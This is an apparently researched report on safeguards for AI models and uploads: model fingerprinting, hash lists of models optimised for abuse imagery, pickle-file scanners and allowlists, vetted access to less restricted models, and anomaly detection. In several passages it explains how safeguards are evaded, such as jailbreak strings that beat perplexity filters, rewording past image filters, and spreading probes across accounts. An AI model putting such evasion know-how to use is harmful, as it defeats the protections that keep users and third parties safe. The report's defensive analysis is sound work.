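To set a threshold, researchers score pairs of models whose ancestry they know, then choose a score that few unrelated pairs reach. Studies often report how many related pairs a method recognises when it wrongly matches 1% of unrelated ones. That error rate would be far too high for a hosting site. With a list of 250 models, an innocent upload would have about a 92% chance of matching at least one entry, if the errors were independent. To flag no more than one innocent upload in 1,000, the site would need a false-match rate of about 1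 in 250,000 per comparison.

No published test comes close to measuring a rate that low. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compared 29 pairs of models. Its own fingerprint, which needs only the weights from one part of the model, and an adapted version of HuRef both separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. But a method that wrongly matched 10% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 28 such pairs. The paper lists false matches in large collections of models, and merging and fine-tuning meant to defeat the fingerprint, as problems that need more study.

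### Testing a model's behaviour

A checker who can't obtain the weights can still send prompts to the model. For fingerprints based on natural behaviour, the checker finds prompts that a base model and its descendants answer in a characteristic way, then counts how many of those answers the suspect model gives.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. The fingerprint shows up only when someone asks that question, whereas a watermark marks ordinary outputs.

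The threshold is the number of correct answers that counts as proof. Suppose a developer plants ten questions, each with one of 256 possible answers. An unrelated model that picked from those answers at random would get three or more right about once in 140,000 tests. The developer could therefore set the threshold at three and still recognise a copy that had lost the other seven answers.

This calculation is valid only if the developer fixed the answers in advance. Chain & Hash, one of the methods that *ImF* describes, uses cryptography to choose the answers, so the developer can't pick convenient ones after seeing how a rival's model responds. *ImF* also warns that the questions and answers in such schemes often have little to do with each other. An unnatural pair may be easier for someone else to notice.

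Planted fingerprints are of limited use against abusive models, because people who tune a model for abuse have no reason to mark it. The base model's developer could plant a fingerprint that survives the tuning, but it would identify only the base model.

### How well fingerprints survive changes

Three evaluations tested whether fingerprints still work on altered language models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used 48 models derived from six base families. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) compared 22 suspect models with a shared list of possible parents, which included close relatives of the true parent. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) used descendants of five base models and tested natural responses.

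| Fingerprint | Test | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef | 48 derived models, six families | 100% |
| REEF | The same 48 models | 100% |
| REEF | 22 suspects, close relatives among the candidates | 68% |
| Planted (Instructional Fingerprinting) | 48 test cases, six families | 52.1% |
| Planted (Chain & Hash) | 48 test cases, six families | 58.3% |
| Natural responses, black-box | After further training | 87% to 96%, depending on the base model |
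| Natural responses, black-box | After quantization | 81% to 98%, depending on the base model |

The two results for REEF are compatible because they come from different tasks. In the first, REEF only had to identify the right base model, while in the second it had to identify a suspect's direct parent from a list that also included the parent's close relatives. In the second task, it ranked the right parent first for 15 of the 22 suspects and among the top three for 21. REEF therefore seems good at finding the right family but less good at telling its members apart.

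The planted fingerprints' scores measure how often the model gave the secret answer, so they aren't directly comparable with those of HuRef and REEF. The natural responses wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. That rate may be low enough to start an investigation into one suspected copy, but it is too high for checking every upload against a long list.

Studies disagree about how durable planted fingerprints are. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that some fell to 0% after fine-tuning and that merging can erase them. *CTCC* (2025) found that pruning made most of the older methods it tested much less effective. By contrast, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantization and that most survived fine-tuning on two public datasets. Each paper presents a new method and reports good results for it, so independent tests would be more convincing.

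Fine-tuning on public datasets is also a weak test of whether a fingerprint survives deliberate removal. Someone who knows how the fingerprint works could design changes to defeat it, as attackers do with perceptual hashes. These results are therefore better evidence that fingerprints can identify ordinary derived models than that they can withstand a determined evader.

A model's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances from seven base models that covers 13 kinds of change. Some of these, such as a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or different sampling settings, leave the weights alone. They can't affect a comparison of weights, but they may disrupt a fingerprint based on the model's answers.

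All these tests used language models. The abusive models that hosting sites have reported removing are mostly or entirely image generators, so it is unclear how well the results apply to them.

### False claims of ownership

A company could also misuse a fingerprint to claim someone else's model. *SELF* (2025) showed that HuRef can make two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, look closely related if the person running the comparison chooses the inputs dishonestly. Neither model has to change, unlike in a forced collision between images, where the attacker must alter a picture.

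One remedy is for a neutral party to choose the inputs. SELF's fingerprint reduces the problem by relying on mathematical properties of the attention weights, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. The problem would also matter for a list of abusive models, because a false match could get an innocent developer's work removed.

### Why a durable fingerprint can flag innocent models

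A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning suits a developer looking for unlicensed copies, because every descendant of the developer's model is relevant. A hosting site may instead need to identify one descendant without flagging the rest. If people have fine-tuned 1,000 models from one base and one of them produces abuse images, a fingerprint of that model that mainly reflects the base will probably match the other 999 too.

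Making the fingerprint more durable doesn't help, because the abusive model and the innocent ones share most of their weights. The site could in principle subtract the base model's weights and compare only the changes, which would be more specific to the abusive model but probably also easier to evade. For now, a similarity match is better used to choose which uploads to test than to block them automatically.

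### What companies promised and what sites report

AI companies also promised Thorn and All Tech Is Human that they would remove from their platforms and search results models built specifically to produce CSAM. When Thorn (2024) announced these child-safety commitments in April 2024, the signatories included Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image generators.

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) separates models that can produce abuse images from models that someone has optimised to produce them. A host can restore a model from the first group once it has added safeguards, but should never host one from the second. The paper recommends that platforms remove any file whose cryptographic hash matches a known model in the second group.

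The paper suggested sharing those hashes across the industry, but this was not one of the commitments. Thorn offers its own collection of hashes on request and warns that the collection is incomplete. The paper also notes that offenders merge existing models into new ones, which won't match any listed file.

When Civitai confirms a user's report about a model, it removes the model, adds its hash to an internal list and blocks further uploads of the same file. It also searches its existing collection every day. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that in about a year Civitai removed 258 models optimised to produce AI-generated CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. By January 2025, it had removed 183 (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*).

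The 380 blocked uploads suggest that exact hashes are useful despite being fragile, because people try to upload the same files again. The figure can't show how many altered copies got through. The companies reported the numbers themselves, and Thorn did not check them.

Invoke, which makes image-generation software, uses Thorn's list instead. Its hosted service recorded no attempts to upload a listed model, but over the same period it detected 3,302 prompts that sought sexual content involving children. The people who wrote those prompts were apparently using models not on the list, so a list of abusive models would not have stopped them.

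The larger gap is at the first upload. Civitai had no system for testing new models before hosting them, and said its reliance on user reports could delay detection. It blamed a lack of automated tests and computing hardware. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025) said model-hosting sites in general were still not consistently checking models before hosting them.

Testing an image generator for abuse also poses a legal problem because the test may produce illegal images. Thorn suggests connecting the generator directly to a classifier, which would return a score without rendering a picture.

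### The British offence

In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes programs, electronic information and services, so it appears to cover model weight files as well as finished apps.

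The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence takes effect only once the government brings it into force by regulations. In late August, the official text still marked it as not in force. Separate Home Office guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, describes for police the new offences covering "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images.

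The Act protects people who didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what a tool was for. It also protects those who received one unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting site commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A match with a verified hash would probably give the site that knowledge. But the exemption doesn't require a site to look for matches, so any pressure to check uploads has to come from other rules or voluntary commitments.

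Investigators and Ofcom have their own legal defences. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can also allow suitable organisations to possess these generators for testing. This could make entries for a shared list easier to verify.

### Private use and general-purpose models

A hosting site can't scan the copies that people run at home. Invoke builds the list into its open-source software too, but it receives no data from those copies, so it can't tell whether the block works. The British offence covers possession, so once it is in force, even a private copy will be illegal. Police who seize a computer could use file hashes to find listed models on it, and similarity measures to find altered ones.

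A match with known weights shows only where a model's weights came from, so other evidence is needed to establish what the model was for. Portnoff and Simpson note that in November 2024 the base model most popular with offenders on dark-web abuse forums was a general-purpose image generator. Invoke reports the same difficulty with nudification tools. It can't reliably distinguish a model built to undress people from one that merely can, because the evidence is often in the maker's advertising, not in the weight file.

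## Allowlists and anomaly detection compared with known-bad lists

A known-bad list lets through whatever it doesn't contain. An allowlist refuses everything not approved, and anomaly detection flags departures from normal use, so both can stop harmful things that nobody has seen before. But they also tend to stop more harmless things than an exact known-bad list does.

### Approved programs

Organisations use allowlists to control which programs may run on their computers. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) describes how administrators compile the list from information that software makers supply, or by scanning a clean, unused computer. According to the guide, allowlisting can stop unknown malware much more effectively than conventional antivirus software.

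Cryptographic hashes work better on an allowlist than on a known-bad list, where changing one bit of a malicious file defeats the match. An allowlist blocks the file however many versions the attacker makes, because none of them is on the list.

Allowlists that identify programs by hash can block legitimate updates. A security patch changes a program's hash, so the patched program won't run until someone adds the new hash to the list. If nobody removes the old hash, the vulnerable version can still run. An organisation can save work by approving everything that a trusted publisher has digitally signed, but that also allows the publisher's outdated versions and any products the organisation didn't want.

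Sedgewick and colleagues recommend starting an allowlist in monitoring mode, which records unlisted programs without blocking them. They also warn that an allowlist needs dedicated staff. It suits centrally managed computers that always run the same programs, such as a public kiosk with only a web browser. They consider it generally unworkable on home computers, which nobody manages centrally.

### Model files that can run code

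Shared AI models allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of list. Many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object and can call almost any Python function. Someone can therefore publish a file that looks like an ordinary model but steals passwords when a user loads it. This danger is separate from anything the model might generate.

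*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Pickle use may be declining, but the two figures can't show how fast, because the earlier survey included older repositories and identified formats by file extension alone.

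Users have three main defences:

- **Scanners** read a file without loading it and look for functions on a known-bad list. ModelScan and PickleScan, both in use on Hugging Face, work mainly this way.
- **Restricted loaders** let a file call only the functions on an allowlist. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has one built in. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues developed, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model and generates a separate allowlist for each library.
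- **Safer formats** such as SafeTensors store only a model's weights, so the file contains no code to check.

The security company Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a list of dangerous functions can never be complete, because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. Malicious files have got past scanners by using functions missing from the scanners' lists or packaging the scanners can't read.

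Kellas and colleagues tested several defences on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) later ran more tools, including their own ModelShield, on the same files. ModelShield runs each model in a controlled environment and checks its behaviour against 195 harmful patterns.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
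|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Known-bad list | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | Mainly known-bad list | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One fixed allowlist | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelShield | Watching behaviour | 44.0% | 0% |

The allowlists stopped every malicious file but also blocked far more harmless ones than the scanners flagged. PyTorch's loader blocked 37.7% of the harmless models, but that figure depends heavily on which models were in the test. The loader accepted every harmless model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four, so 37.7% is those four libraries' share of the harmless models. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that the loader would block.

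ModelShield's 44% partly reflects what it counts as harmful. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything in that category, and most of these only printed a message to show that an attack was possible.

When an allowlist blocks legitimate models, developers may switch it off. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models would load, which left users to rely on scanners or their own judgement. An attack that combines approved functions can also get past an allowlist, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on these loaders.

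SafeTensors avoids these errors, and Trail of Bits recommends safer formats over any pickle file, even one its own scanner has checked. But because a SafeTensors file contains only weights, users need to get the code for the model's structure separately. The format also doesn't protect against weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

### Four different results for one scanner

Trail of Bits makes Fickling, a scanner that uses an allowlist. In 2025 the company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few functions. It put the harmless functions on a new allowlist for machine-learning files. Its own test of that list went very well, but three later tests of Fickling produced quite different results.

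| Who ran the test | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 100% | 1% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| Qin and colleagues | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Ali and Case | 2.4% | 100% |

The second row comes from Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*.

The later tests may not have used the new allowlist at all. Qin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Fickling's default list, which permits only a few basic Python functions. The machine-learning allowlist works only if a program switches it on before loading a model, according to Fickling's page on PyPI, the main index of Python software. Trail of Bits also tested its allowlist under favourable conditions. The harmless files came from the site it had used to build the list, and it made the malicious files by inserting attacks into harmless ones.

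Ali and Case's result is the hardest to understand, because a tool that flags every harmless file would normally flag most malicious ones too. They report that Fickling couldn't read some file types and crashed on others. They may have counted a failed scan as a wrong answer for both harmless and malicious files.

ModelScan's results vary too. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file, whereas its false alarm rate was 5% to 6% in the other tests. They counted a detection whenever ModelScan reported any issue, which may explain the gap. Organisations choosing a scanner should therefore test it on their own files, with the settings they plan to use.

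Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tries to reduce false alarms by checking how a file uses a function. It traces the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to assess whether the suspicious part looks like an attack. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. But with a small OpenAI model instead, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

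### Approving people

Companies also use allowlists of people. They give approved users a model with fewer restrictions than the one everyone else gets. This helps with requests that a prompt filter can't judge from the wording alone.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, but it sends many cybersecurity and biology questions to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and they apply through separate programmes for security work and the life sciences.

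Approved users still face restrictions, including a list of forbidden uses. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, limits the approval to one organisation's account and the uses described in the application. Anthropic monitors those uses and can withdraw the approval. It also continues to block prohibited activities such as large-scale data theft.

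OpenAI describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a framework based on identity and trust. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), users can verify their identity with a photo of a government document but must also apply for access to the best security tools. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks.

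These programmes exclude many people with legitimate reasons to use the models. Only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June about 200 did, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic has since created three tiers of access for security work, and customers on ordinary paid plans can apply for one, according to its help pages. Users can review their own code without approval, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt other legitimate work, such as analysing malware.

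Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the checks banks make on their customers. Helton finds it unclear whether the programme's purpose is safety or protection from legal liability.

Criminals can also take over approved accounts. Suppose 1,000 approved organisations have 20 users each, and one user in 1,000 loses control of an account each year. Criminals would gain access to 20 approved accounts a year, even if the company had vetted every applicant perfectly. An approved user may also misuse the model deliberately, so the company still has to monitor what approved accounts do.

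Allowlists are least practical for open-ended conversation because people can ask a chatbot almost anything, whereas model files mostly use the same few functions. A bank could offer customers 50 approved questions as buttons, but a general assistant limited to approved questions would lose most of its value. An AI agent's permitted actions, such as which tools it can call and which websites it can visit, are easier to list.

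### Text that a model finds improbable

One kind of anomaly detector for prompts measures perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is

**perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).**

Here p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

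Some jailbreaks contain a string of characters that a program found by trial and error. These strings usually look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter can catch them easily. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each and 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1 in 5,000 each. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60. A filter will therefore detect such strings more reliably if it checks short stretches of text separately.

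Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether a request is harmful. Computer code, a table of part numbers or a message in a rare language may get a high score, while a harmful request in fluent prose gets a low one, so researchers have developed automated attacks that produce fluent prompts. Attackers may not need automation, since plain rewording often got past the image services that Mustafa and colleagues tested. A perplexity filter would probably have stopped few of those prompts, because they resembled ordinary requests.

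### Repeated queries and account histories

A service can also look for patterns across requests. Someone searching for a way past a filter often submits many slightly different versions of the same prompt or picture. The service can fingerprint each query and count how many recent queries are nearly identical to it. This uses the same approximate matching as a known-bad list, but compares each query with recent queries instead of known harmful items.

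Black-box attacks on perceptual hashes can take thousands of look-ups per image, and few people have an innocent reason to upload that many versions of one photo. But an attacker who spread 5,000 uploads over 500 accounts would need only 10 from each. Prompts are harder to judge than photos, because a business may legitimately send the same instruction with thousands of different invoices.

Account-level monitoring combines weak evidence from many requests. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the company investigates any account with at least five flags in a month. A user who sends 200 harmless requests has about a 2 in a million chance of reaching five flags. Someone who sends 10 harmful requests, each with a 95% chance of a flag, is practically certain to reach five.

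The calculation assumes that wrong flags are independent, but often they aren't. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day may collect five flags in a week. Monitoring also comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, and it requires the company to keep records. Anthropic stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although some security customers are exempt.

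### Anomaly detectors tested on model files

A detector that learns only from harmless examples can raise more false alarms than one that also learns from malicious examples. In tests on pickle files, Ohayon and colleagues described each file by how often it used each type of pickle instruction. They trained three anomaly detectors on harmless files alone, and several classifiers on both harmless and malicious files. The best anomaly detector overall and the best classifier each caught 87.5% of malicious files, but the anomaly detector wrongly flagged 9.2% of harmless files, compared with 3.1% for the classifier.

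The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 16 malicious files, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by six points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the models that Kellas and colleagues collected, the same type of anomaly detector caught only 42.9% and wrongly flagged 19.2%.

An anomaly detector can also fail because its definition of normal is too narrow. DynaHug learns which requests to the operating system are usual when a harmless model loads. In Ali and Case's test, it flagged all 336 files, harmless and malicious alike. It had been trained on text-generating models, so it treated other kinds of model as abnormal. DynaHug is designed to use a separate detector for each type of task, so the test probably understates how well it could work with the right training.

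Classifiers have a milder form of this problem. When Ohayon and colleagues trained their best classifier on their own files and tested it on Kellas and colleagues' collection, it still caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests and new abuse images are both so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 in a million requests are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It would flag about 1,000 harmless requests and only 9 or 10 harmful ones.

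- Of the 10 harmful requests, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 999,990 harmless requests, it flags about 1,000.
- In total it flags about 1,010 requests, of which fewer than 10 are harmful.

More than 99% of the flags are therefore wrong. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, because it would add only half a correct flag.

Ali and Case found the same effect on Hugging Face. They ran four scanners on 10,000 uploaded models and got 565 flags, only 8 of them for malicious files. This case was easier than the example above, because malicious files were 80 times as common as harmful requests are in that example.

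The problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because such a large share of the test files are malicious. In the collection of 336 models, a quarter were malicious, and 82% of the files that ModelScan flagged were malicious. If only 8 files in 10,000 were malicious and ModelScan's error rates stayed the same, about 1% of the files it flagged would be malicious.

A service that can't review every flag could still apply a slower check to flagged requests or wait for several flags from the same account before acting. Refusing every flagged request automatically would be harder to justify, because it would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every 9 or 10 harmful ones.

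### The four approaches compared

The table adds learned classifiers, which earlier sections described for prompts and for unseen images.

| | Known-bad list | Allowlist | Anomaly detection | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must know beforehand | Which items are harmful | Which items are acceptable | What normal use looks like | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless material |
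| Effect of a small change to a harmful item | Defeats an exact match; approximate matching tolerates some changes | None, because the item is still not approved | May make the item look more normal or less | Usually little, unless an attacker chose the change to fool the classifier |
| Response to something new and harmful | Misses it | Blocks it | Flags it only if it looks unusual | Catches it if it resembles the training examples |
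| Response to something new and harmless | Lets it through | Blocks it until someone approves it | May flag it | Usually lets it through |
| False alarms | Very few with exact matching, more with a loose threshold | Many where legitimate use varies | Many where normal use varies | Depends on the threshold and the training data |
| Upkeep | Add new harmful items | Add new acceptable items and remove outdated ones | Relearn what is normal as use changes | Retrain as attacks and ordinary use change |

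### When a second layer helps

Services often combine several of these defences. The benefit depends on how much their failures overlap. For two layers, A and B,

**share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses.**

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% still get past, and the second layer adds only cost and false alarms.

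Qin and colleagues ran ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven malicious files with unusual packaging. None of the three could read any of the files, so using all three was no better than using one. All three also flagged each of 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, so requiring all three to agree before rejecting a model would not have prevented any of these false alarms.

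Scanners with different weaknesses work better together. ModelShield found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, and Ali and Case checked how many of them other scanners could detect. Fickling caught 33 and ModelAudit, another scanner, caught 38. Together they caught all 41, according to the paper's counts by file format, which show that Fickling detected every plain pickle file and ModelAudit detected everything in the other formats. These counts contradict the paper's statement that some of the 41 escaped every other tool. ModelScan and PickleScan, which both rely mainly on lists of dangerous functions, together missed at least 8.

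A service must also decide what to do when its layers give conflicting results. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners gives. This catches the largest number of malicious files, but a harmless model gets a warning if even one scanner wrongly flags it.

Using the layers in sequence can remove many of those mistakes. ModelShield takes about 18 seconds per model on average, so checking all 10,000 models in Ali and Case's sample would take roughly 49 hours on one machine, while checking only the 565 flagged by the faster scanners would take about 3 hours. This second check would probably clear nearly all the false alarms, since ModelShield raised none on 252 harmless files in the earlier test. But it would also clear 3 of the 8 malicious models, two because they crashed before their harmful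 code could run and one because it read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

A system also shouldn't treat a file as safe when it can't read it. Refusing every unreadable file would have stopped the seven specially packaged files. But it would also have blocked many harmless models, because ModelScan failed to finish scanning about a fifth of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' main test.

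When a company relaxes its classifiers for a verified user, the relaxed classifiers also apply to anyone who steals that user's account. The remaining safeguards are the blocks on prohibited uses and the monitoring of the account. Monitoring will be less effective if the thief's requests resemble the owner's normal security work.
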